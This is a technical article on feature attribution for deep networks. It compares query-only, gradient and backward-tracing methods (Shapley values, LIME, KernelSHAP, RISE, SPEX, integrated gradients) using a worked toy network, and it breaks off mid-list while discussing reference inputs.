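# Model-agnostic attribution for deep networks: tracing an output back to its causes and testing the result

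## What an attribution is and what access to the model it requires

Feature attribution is a technique for explaining a single output of a trained machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model, one input and the output to be explained, and returns a list of scores, called the attribution, that measure how much each part of the input contributed to that output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the fields of a loan application. Some methods score the units inside the model in the same way. People usually display an image's attribution as a heatmap laid over the picture.

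Developers use attributions largely to find faults. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) examined a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, they noticed that several atoms of one molecule had identical attributions even though their neighbours differed. The cause was the architecture, which never fully combined the features of single atoms with those of atom pairs.

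An attribution score describes the model, not the world. If an attribution method gives income a high score in a credit model, that does not show that a higher income would prevent defaults. Showing that would require a causal model of borrowers, which no attribution method supplies.

### What a trained network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of layers. The basic step of a layer is y = Φ(Wx + b), where x is the list of numbers that enters the layer, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and Φ is a simple function applied separately to each entry of Wx + b. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while people use the model.

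A common choice for Φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. A nonlinear function like this makes the effect of one input depend on the others. Without one, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and attribution would be easy because each input would contribute its weight times its value.

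A forward pass runs an input through all the layers, and the value each unit takes is its activation. A classifier then produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a language model produces one for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. A final formula converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution explains one number, so its user has to choose between a logit and a probability. The choice can change the attribution, because an input can raise the probability of "cat" just by lowering the logit of "dog".

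The gradient of an output gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Software computes all these rates in a single backward pass, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule step by step towards the inputs. The backward pass needs a record of the operations the network performed, called the computation graph. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes it as a graph without loops, in which each node is an elementary operation such as a matrix multiplication, an addition or a ReLU, and each edge is a flow of data. Every node holds a function that turns the gradient at its output into gradients at its inputs. Several attribution methods send quantities other than gradients back along the same graph.

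### An example network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how methods work and where they part ways:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = 2·h1 − h2

The network has no biases. For the input x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the hidden units take the values h1 = ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 and h2 = ReLU(2 + 1) = 3, and the output is y = 6 − 3 = 3. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0.

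Near this input, both ReLUs pass their values unchanged, so the network reduces to y = 3·x1 − 3·x2. The gradient is therefore 3 for x1 and −3 for x2. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises y from 3 to 3.3.

It is hard to say how much of the output of 3 comes from each input, because the effect of x2 depends on x1. When x1 is 2, switching x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 6 to 3. When x1 is 0, the same switch lowers it only from 0 to −1, because h1 is already off and x2 can act only through h2. The attribution to x2 has to represent both effects with one number, and there is more than one reasonable way to choose it.

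Hidden units are simpler here because the output is a plain sum over them, with h1 contributing 2·3 = 6 and h2 contributing −3. In deeper networks, internal units pose the same problem as inputs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) finds that researchers use perturbation, gradients and linear approximation for both input features and model components.

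### Four formal terms

Write f for the function the network computes, x for the input and aᵢ for the score of feature i.

The reference input, or baseline, is an input x′ that represents the absence of the features, so the quantity to explain is f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They use a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros for text.

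Completeness is the property that the scores sum to the output minus the output at the reference input: Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

Backward-tracing methods pass a score, called relevance, from the output towards the inputs. Conservation means that the total relevance stays the same from one step to the next: Σ Rᵢ (entering the step) = Σ Rⱼ (leaving it).

An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same attribution to any two networks that compute the same function. That is, if f(x) = g(x) for every x, then aᵢ(f) = aᵢ(g) for every feature i.

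In the example network, completeness requires the scores of x1 and x2 to sum to 3. The pairs (6, −3), (5, −2) and (100, −97) all qualify, so completeness alone guarantees little. Conservation holds in the hidden layer, where 6 and −3 also sum to 3. If no relevance is lost between the output and the inputs, the input scores sum to f(x). This matches completeness only if the network returns 0 at the reference input, as the example network does. A network with biases often returns a nonzero value there.

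Implementation invariance needs an example of its own, and Sundararajan and colleagues supply one with two small networks:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

G = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

F and G give the same output for every input, since both return 0 whenever x1 is below 1. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both return 1. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the layers, scores the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in F but 2 and −1 in G when the reference is all zeros. The scores differ because the number entering the outer ReLU at the reference input is −1 in F and 0 in G. In F that number rises from −1 to 1, and the ReLU blocks the half of the rise that is below zero, so DeepLIFT halves every score. Integrated gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages gradients between the reference input and the actual one, and gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

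*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) agrees that DeepLIFT is not implementation-invariant and, like Sundararajan and colleagues, says the same of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the oldest of the methods that trace relevance backward. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list DeepLIFT's standard rule as implementation-invariant in one table but mark the property as conditional in another. The conditional entry is the one to trust, because one counterexample refutes a general property.

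How much the failure matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which inputs drove a decision has reason to object if the attribution varies with the network's wiring, but someone studying the wiring does not. For scores of internal units, the property has no clear meaning, because two equivalent networks need not have matching units.

### Five choices hidden in every method

Methods that meet the same formal properties can still disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, who found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey's survey traces much of this disagreement to five choices that users rarely see: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. Each method depends on at least one of these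 choices, but none needs all five. The example network is small enough to show how each choice affects the scores.

The value function defines the model's output when only some features are present. If only x1 = 2 is present and absent features are set to zero, the value is f(2, 0) = 6. But if x2 is always half of x1 in the data, a value function that infers missing features from the present ones fills in x2 = 1 and returns f(2, 1) = 3. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree in general only if the features are statistically independent, which real features seldom are.

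The reference sets the point of comparison. Changing it from all zeros to x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, where the output is −1, increases the amount to explain from 3 to 4. All of it is attributed to x1, and x2's score drops to 0 because x2 no longer differs from the reference. Both results are valid, but they describe different comparisons, so readers can't tell which one a heatmap shows unless it is published with its reference input.

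Some methods add up changes along a path, which is the route from the reference to the input. In this example, switching on x1 first attributes 6 to x1 and then −3 to x2. Switching on x2 first attributes −1 to x2 and then 4 to x1. Both routes total 3. A straight line from the reference to the input also gives 6 and −3 here, though in most networks it would match neither stepwise route.

The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method uses to fit a simple model around the original input. Small random nudges around (2, 1) never reach the bend in either ReLU, so a fitted linear model has slopes of 3 and −3. If the method either keeps each input or sets it to zero, and weights the four combinations equally, one combination turns h1 off and the best-fitting slopes become 2.5 and −2.

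The conservation rule governs how a unit's relevance divides among the units that feed it. Unit h1 has a relevance of 6 and a value of 3, which is the sum of 4 from x1 and −1 from x2. Splitting the relevance in proportion to these signed contributions gives 8 to x1 and −2 to x2. Splitting it by their absolute size gives 4.8 to x1 and 1.2 to x2. Both splits add up to 6, but x2 counts against the output in the first and in favour of it in the second.

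Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and the arithmetic supports this. Their conclusion also applies to methods that work without a baseline, which is a common selling point. Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues (2025) describe their backward-tracing method this way in *DLBacktrace*. Such a method avoids an explicit choice of reference, but it still has to fix a rule for dividing relevance.

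### Faithfulness, stability and cost

Since the formal properties leave so much open, anyone who relies on an attribution has to test it. Three things deserve measurement.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model does. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, the degree to which the attribution agrees with what a person would expect. A heatmap that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog is plausible because a person would have looked at the dog, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the grass.

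Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Adebayo and colleagues of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through each ReLU. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, which erased what the networks had learned. The heatmaps still looked much the same. A heatmap that barely depends on the weights cannot be evidence of what the weights do, even if it looks sensible.

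It is just as easy to make the reverse error and reject an accurate heatmap because it looks wrong. A heatmap that highlights the background may be accurate if the model relies on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues found leaf pixels highlighted in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and pointed out that an object's setting may contribute to the prediction. Looking at the heatmap therefore doesn't show whether the method or the model is at fault. The usual tests remove features in the order of their scores and record how the output changes, but they have a weakness too, because the training data may have contained nothing like the damaged input.

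Stability is the degree to which the scores stay the same when the input changes slightly, or when a method that uses random samples runs again. In the example network, the gradient is unstable near x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, where the sum inside h1 is exactly 0. The gradient for x1 changes sign, from 3 just to one side of that point to −1 just to the other, though the output hardly changes.

Attribution methods differ widely in the computing time and memory they need. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 of each. Exact Shapley values average a feature's effect over every combination of the other features, so they require an output for each of the 2ᵈ subsets of d features, which is more than a million outputs for 20 features.

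### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

The attributions a user can compute also depend on how much of the model they can access. The literature on access uses one word for two different things.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, call an approach model-agnostic if it treats the model as a black box, so that the user only needs to submit inputs and collect outputs. They argue that this lets the user replace a model without changing the form of its explanations, and compare a neural network with a different kind of model. The explanation can also use words even when the network works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) keeps this usage and defines the term by "only query access" to the function being explained, though "query-only" is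 the clearer name.

Other authors call a method model-agnostic if it runs on many architectures without special code for each. The method may read everything inside the model. "Architecture-independent" describes this better, and it is the only sense in which the word fits two recent tools:

- DynamicLRP, by Lee and Millan Arias, attaches its rules to elementary operations, so that a new architecture built from familiar operations needs no new code. It reads the computation graph and the activations.
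- DLBacktrace, by Sankarapu and colleagues, begins by constructing a graph from the model's weights and architecture. The developers' package page, Lexsi Labs' *DLBacktrace*, shows that the current version loads the model itself into PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. It also lists the supported layer types. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, the user has to name the model family, so the independence from architecture has limits as well.

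Neither tool can explain a model that its owner offers only as an online service. Sarpong and Commey add to the confusion over the label, since they class gradient and backward-tracing methods as model-specific because these require a differentiable model. The same method can therefore be labelled model-agnostic in one paper and model-specific in another, so it is safer to check what access to the model a method needs than to rely on the label.

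| Family | What the method reads | Sense in which it is model-agnostic | Work for one attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only methods | Outputs for inputs of the user's choice | Query-only, and so architecture-independent too | Many forward passes |
| Gradient methods | Gradients of the output | Architecture-independent, if the model is differentiable | One forward and backward pass, or up to several hundred |
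| Backward-tracing methods | Weights, activations and the structure of the network | Architecture-independent, as far as the rules cover the network's layers or operations | Typically one forward and one backward pass |

Full access permits every method in the table, including the query-only ones. It is also required for scoring an internal unit, which involves reading or overwriting that unit's activation. A user who can only send inputs and receive outputs is limited to the methods in the first row and has to compensate for the missing access with more queries.

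## Scoring inputs when the model can only be queried

Query-only methods score features by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. The user first groups the input into features, then decides what replaces a removed feature, chooses which combinations of features to query, and turns the outputs into scores.

The first step is to group the input into features, because the number of features affects how many queries are needed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and divided photographs into super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. In a prompt, the features may be words, sentences or whole documents. The grouping also limits what the scores can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that super-pixel scores cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the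 whole picture.

With a language model, the user also has to reduce a written answer to one number. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model's original answer fixed, removes parts of the prompt, and measures the average log-probability that the model then assigns to the answer's tokens. This works on a closed model only if the service returns token probabilities.

### What replaces a removed feature

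Most networks cannot accept an input with a hole in it, so something has to fill the gap. Write S for the set of features that stay and v(S) for the resulting output. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, set out three ways to define it, where X is a random example from the data:

- Single reference: v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere)
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S]

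Replacing missing features with a single reference value takes the fewest queries, one per combination. For example, LIME greys out super-pixels, and SPEX replaces words with a mask token. Marginal replacement fills in values from other examples and averages the outputs, so a background set of 100 examples requires 100 queries per combination. It ignores any dependence between the missing features and those that remain. Conditional replacement accounts for that dependence, but the user first has to estimate how the missing features are distributed given the others, which is difficult when there are many features.

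The choice can reverse the sign of a score. In the earlier case, x2 is always half of x1 in the data. If the example network's average output is 1, then under conditional replacement v(x1), v(x2) and v(both) are all 3. The inputs are interchangeable, so splitting the rise from 1 to 3 evenly gives each a score of 1. Yet raising x2 alone never raises this network's output. Its score is positive because x1 can be inferred from x2.

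Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over which kind of replacement is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that conditional replacement confuses association with causation, and recommend marginal replacement for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement in risk management, because marginal replacement evaluates the model on input combinations that never occur. The two sides are answering different questions. Someone debugging a network wants to know what the network does with x2, which favours marginal replacement. Someone asking which information predicts the network's output has reason to choose conditional replacement.

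The rest of this section uses zeros as the single reference. The example network then has v(none) = 0, v(x1) = 6, v(x2) = −1 and v(both) = 3.

### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest score is the drop in output when one feature goes and all the others stay:

aᵢ = v(all) − v(all except i)

Researchers call this occlusion when the feature is a patch of an image. The method takes d + 1 queries for d features. In the example network, x1 scores 3 − (−1) = 4 and x2 scores 3 − 6 = −3.

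These scores sum to 1, although the output rose by 3 from the reference. On its own, x1 adds 6 and x2 adds −1, so the output would rise by 5 if their effects were additive. It rises by only 3 because the interaction between them contributes −2. Removing either input removes the whole interaction, so leave-one-out scoring counts the −2 in both scores, which makes their sum 2 too low.

Redundant features cause a worse error. If two passages in a prompt both state the answer, deleting either one alone may leave the output unchanged, so both score zero.

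### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. For features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks feature i. It is easier to read as an average over orderings. Switch the features on one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average over all orders.

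The example network has only two orders, the stepwise routes described earlier, which give (6, −3) and (4, −1). The averages are 5 for x1 and −2 for x2. The steps in each order lead from v(none) to v(both), so each order is complete and its scores sum to 3, as do the averages. Each input now gets half of the interaction, instead of all of it as in the leave-one-out scores. Two redundant passages would likewise share the credit.

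Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions together: the scores are complete, interchangeable features score the same, a feature that never changes the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores. The proof takes v as given, so it does not settle how to replace missing features. Sarpong and Commey cite Sundararajan and Najmi, who found four different quantities called "Shapley values", so a publication should state which one it computes.

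Sarpong and Commey consider the exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Permutation sampling approximates it by averaging over a random selection of orders. Its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the example network, a single order gives x1 a score of either 6 or 4, while averaging 100 random orders gives an estimate with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

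### LIME and KernelSHAP

Another approach is to query many random combinations and fit a linear model to the outputs. Let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not. The linear model is

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

and its coefficients serve as the scores. LIME chooses them to minimise

Σ π(z) · (v(z) − g(z))²,  with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

where D is the distance between the altered input and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME also caps the number of nonzero coefficients so that a person can read the result. Each sample costs one query. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a random forest, which took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction of the Inception image network took around ten minutes on 2016 hardware.

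The fitted coefficients depend on the width σ. If all four input combinations of the example network have equal weight, the coefficients are 5 and −2. If the weight halves with each removed input, they become 4.67 and −2.33. As σ shrinks further, they approach 4 and −3, the leave-one-out scores.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, fits the same linear model with different weights:

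π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of combinations of size |S|. The weight is infinite when S is empty or full, so the fit has to match v(none) and v(all) exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a fit to every combination returns the Shapley values. In the example network, the exact matches force φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 3. The other two outputs, 6 and −1, carry equal weight, and the closest pair that sums to 3 is 5 and −2.

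The weights are largest for very small and very large combinations, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to see. With ten features, a combination of one or nine features gets 70 times the weight of a combination of five. In practice, KernelSHAP fits only a sample of combinations, and according to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), an accurate estimate for one input can take thousands of queries.

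### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, designed a method for images that avoids super-pixels. It dims the picture with N random masks and scores each pixel by a weighted average of the masks:

aᵢ ≈ [ 1 / (N · E[mᵢ]) ] · Σ v(m) · mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the mask's value at pixel i, between 0 and 1, and each mask requires one query. To make a mask, RISE randomly switches the cells of a coarse grid on or off, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse masks because switching pixels independently would create far too many possible masks, and because slight changes to scattered pixels can change a classifier's output substantially.

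*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, a pixel's RISE score is the average output over the masks that keep that pixel. If each input of the example network is kept with probability one half, x1 scores (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5 and x2 scores (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. The score for x2 is positive even though x2 lowers the output, because a RISE score is an average output, while the other methods compute a difference. The score for x2 is, however, below the average over all four masks, which is 2. RISE scores are therefore useful for ranking pixels, but their signs are not meaningful.

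| Method | Scores for x1 and x2 | Queries for d features |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 and −3 | d + 1 |
| Shapley values, exact | 5 and −2 | 2ᵈ |
| LIME, weight halving per removed input | 4.67 and −2.33 | One per sample, 5,000 in an early example |
| KernelSHAP, all combinations | 5 and −2 | 2ᵈ, or one per sampled combination |
| RISE, each input kept half the time | 4.5 and 1 | One per mask |

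### Noise and unfamiliar inputs

Any method that samples combinations can return different scores on a second run. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this variation because samples far from the input being explained get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations that users should not overlook. The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with new random samples, which doubles the number of model queries.

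Language models that choose words at random add further noise, because the same combination can produce different outputs. The Shapley scores may then no longer sum to the change they should explain, a property called completeness. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two remedies. Storing the first answer to each combination and reusing it restores completeness, but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers per combination gives steadier scores that reflect the model's behavior more accurately, but it requires more queries and does not restore exact completeness.

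Taking more samples does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A photograph with grey patches, or a sentence full of mask tokens, may resemble nothing in the training data, and the model's output on it may be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval piece of a picture on a plain background as a balloon, in which case the score reflects the shape of the cut-out. A developer can also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs to deceive LIME and SHAP.

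Correlated features make this worse. If x2 is always half of x1, then the queries for v(x1) and v(x2) both use inputs that never occur, and every score in the table above depends on those queries. Conditional replacement avoids such inputs but, as the earlier example showed, credits features for the information they carry about other features.

### Interactions in long prompts

Querying takes the most computation for language models, where one prompt may contain hundreds of words and each query runs a large model. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce the number of queries by assuming the model's output has a simple structure.

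SPEX scores combinations of features as well as single ones. Kang and colleagues show why this matters with a film review containing the words "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" a positive score, which doesn't show that the two words are positive only as a pair.

SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. For the example network, let s be −1 for an input that is present and +1 for one that is absent. Then

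v = 2 − 2.5·s1 + s2 − 0.5·s1·s2

reproduces all four outputs. A prompt with n features has 2ⁿ possible terms, but Kang and colleagues find that only a few are large. SPEX chooses its masks according to an error-correcting code, the kind of scheme that recovers a message from a noisy channel, and uses the code to work out which terms are large without trying each one.

The number of queries for n features is about C·2ᵇ·t·log n, and Kang and colleagues set C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. Because of the logarithm, going from 100 features to 1,000 increases the number of queries by only half. But 100 features already require roughly 20,000 queries, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

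ProxySPEX cuts the number of queries by a factor of about ten for equally accurate results. It uses a pattern that Butler and colleagues observed in language models: when a set of features interacts strongly, most of the subsets made by removing one feature also matter. Gradient-boosted trees, which are sequences of small decision trees that each correct earlier trees' errors, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the model's outputs on random masks and reads the large terms off them. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂n queries for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features and about 9,200 to 37,000 for a passage of 512 words. Scoring a long passage word by word still takes many queries, so grouping words into sentences may reduce the number more than a better algorithm would.

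Both teams measured accuracy by predicting the model's output on new random masks and computing R². An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than the average output. SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score features separately. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate than a linear fit across three text tasks and one image-captioning task, with inputs of 60 to 512 features.

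Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP scores have an R² below 0 at this scale. This is weaker evidence against Shapley values than it seems, because a linear fit minimises the error that R² measures, whereas Shapley values are designed to divide credit. In the example network, the exact Shapley values reach an R² of 0.93 and an equally weighted linear fit reaches 0.97, though neither is wrong. Removing the features that each method ranks as most influential is a more informative test of attribution. When Butler and colleagues did this, ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than those of the linear fit.

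### Cheaper Shapley values

Other researchers kept the Shapley value as the target and tried to estimate it better. One way to do this without a larger query budget is to query every combination together with its complement. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). The example network has two such differences, v(both) − v(none) = 3 and v(x1) − v(x2) = 7. Half their sum is 5, the Shapley value of x1, and half of 3 − 7 is −2, the Shapley value of x2. The term −0.5·s1·s2 in the formula above has no effect on these values because it stays the same when present and absent inputs are swapped. *PolySHAP* proves a related result, that KernelSHAP with paired queries gives exactly the scores it would give if it also fitted every interaction between two features.

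Fitting trees to the model's outputs, as ProxySPEX does, and calculating the trees' Shapley values exactly gives a further gain. Because the trees never match the model perfectly, these values are biased, and more queries may not remove the bias. RegressionMSR corrects it by estimating the Shapley values of the trees' errors and adding them to the trees' values. OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees only to find the important interactions among odd numbers of features, then fits those terms directly.

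Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators at a budget of roughly 100 queries per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for a text classifier, an image classifier and two tabular datasets. LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP with better sampling. Output scales differ between columns, so errors are comparable only within a column.

| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 features (×10⁻⁵) | Vision transformer, 16 features (×10⁻⁵) | NHANES, 79 features (×10⁻⁵) | Crime, 101 features |
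|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 350 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 62 | 0.75 |
| Trees without correction | 36 | 4.6 | 70 | 5.3 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 24 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 0.13 |

Permutation sampling uses queries inefficiently at this budget, and uncorrected trees can do even worse. OddSHAP has the best average rank across all eight tasks, but RegressionMSR is slightly ahead on the text and image classifiers shown here. Those two tasks have only fourteen features each, so a user with enough time could compute the exact answer from all 16,384 combinations. The results do not show how well OddSHAP or RegressionMSR handles a prompt of several hundred words.

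In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) extended the combination of trees and correction to interactions. Their estimator, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX on a benchmark of 54 datasets, and without the correction it scales beyond 1,000 features. The correction's sampling error grows with the number of features and the size of the interactions, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly below 30 features. When they explained the image-and-text model CLIP, with about 60 to 72 features, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower and did not improve the result.

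### Which source an answer came from

Users of AI search often want to know which retrieved document an answer relied on. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a language model split the finished answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point. It then calculates Shapley values from the ratings, without generating or judging the answer again for every combination of sources. In tests with GPT-4.1 nano, it balanced token use and accuracy better than leave-one-out scoring or KernelSHAP. But the ratings measure how well a source supports the answer, and the model may have ignored a source that supports its answer perfectly. MaxShapley is therefore better suited to sharing credit among publishers than to studying what the model did.

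Leave-one-out scores follow the model's behaviour more closely, but need one query for every passage or token. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of model evaluations can depend only on the desired accuracy, regardless of prompt length. The proof assumes that interactions among removed tokens weaken quickly as more tokens take part. They tested the method on a small case, a prompt of 12 passages on Llama-3.2-1B, and concede that computing every score directly may be faster there. Each evaluation also calculates gradients and adjusts the model's attention, so the method needs more than query access.

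## Scoring inputs with gradients

A user who can run the model's code can score inputs with gradients, which takes less computation than repeated queries. Training a neural network requires gradients, so software such as PyTorch can already compute them for every standard operation. A new architecture needs no special code as long as it is differentiable, and the backward pass adds little time. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one example on a language model. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took only 0.027, because they switched off the gradients for the weights, which an attribution doesn't use.

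### Gradient times input

A gradient is a rate of change, so it takes no account of how large an input is. Multiplying the two gives a simple attribution:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

With the example network's gradients of 3 and −3, the scores are 2·3 = 6 and 1·(−3) = −3. They sum to the output of 3 because the network uses only ReLU activations and has no biases. On such networks, the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores. In a network with biases, part of the output comes from the biases, so the scores usually don't sum to the output.

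Gradients fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one input:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, although only x could have raised the output. This problem, called saturation, also occurs in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of the image network Inception V4 as a picture fades in from a black reference. The score for the correct class climbs early and then barely changes, so the gradient at the full picture does not reflect most of the rise.

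### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients collects gradients all the way from the reference input to the actual input, including the places where the output was still changing. It follows the straight line

γ(α) = x′ + α·(x − x′)

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Write g(α) for the network's output at the point γ(α). By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

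g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α))

Each term in this sum belongs to one feature. Adding up a feature's term over the whole line gives its score:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα

The scores sum to the integral of g′, which is g(1) − g(0), or f(x) − f(x′), so completeness holds. In the saturation example with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

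Software replaces the integral with an average over m points:

aᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)·(x − x′)),  k = 1, …, m

With m = 1 and a reference of zeros, this is gradient times input. In the saturation example, 5 points give a score of 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96. The shortfall from 1 is the completeness gap, which the user can use to check whether m is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues got within 5% of the integral with the usual 20 to 300 points, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. A small gap does not guarantee that each score is accurate, since errors in different features can cancel. The gap also cannot show whether the reference input is a good choice, because completeness holds for any reference.

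### Where the straight line leads

On the example network, integrated gradients gives the same (6, −3) as gradient times input, because both ReLUs stay on along the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The Shapley values are (5, −2) because their calculation also uses the network's output at (0, 1), a point off that line where h1 is off.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree on the sign of an input's attribution. For the input x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the output is −4, and h1 is off along the entire line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients gives −1 to x1 and −3 to x2. But x1 alone would raise the output to 3, and it doesn't here only because x2 switches h1 off. The Shapley values, 1 and −5, reflect this. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes the underlying weakness, which is that integrated gradients assigns nothing through a unit that is off along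 the whole path. Smooth activation functions do not fix this, since they only replace zero gradients with tiny ones.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different attributions, and neither method is simply right. For the function min(x1, x2) at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, integrated gradients credits x1 with the whole output, because x1 is the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these attributions "somewhat subjective".

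They also argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* notes that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. Such theorems justify using a straight-line path, but the user still has to choose its starting point.

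### Choosing the reference input

Choosing the reference is the most important decision in using integrated gradients. Because each score is multiplied by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), any feature equal to its reference value scores 0. With a black reference, black pixels get no credit, even if they are part of a killer whale that the network has recognised. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading and the reference were both 0, blood sugar would get no credit for the high predicted risk.

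Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose output is near zero and which carries no signal of its own. The second condition matters because someone could alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero. That picture would pass the first condition, but traces of it would show up in the attribution. Common choices for images each have a drawback:

- Zeros give a black image, which hides dark features.
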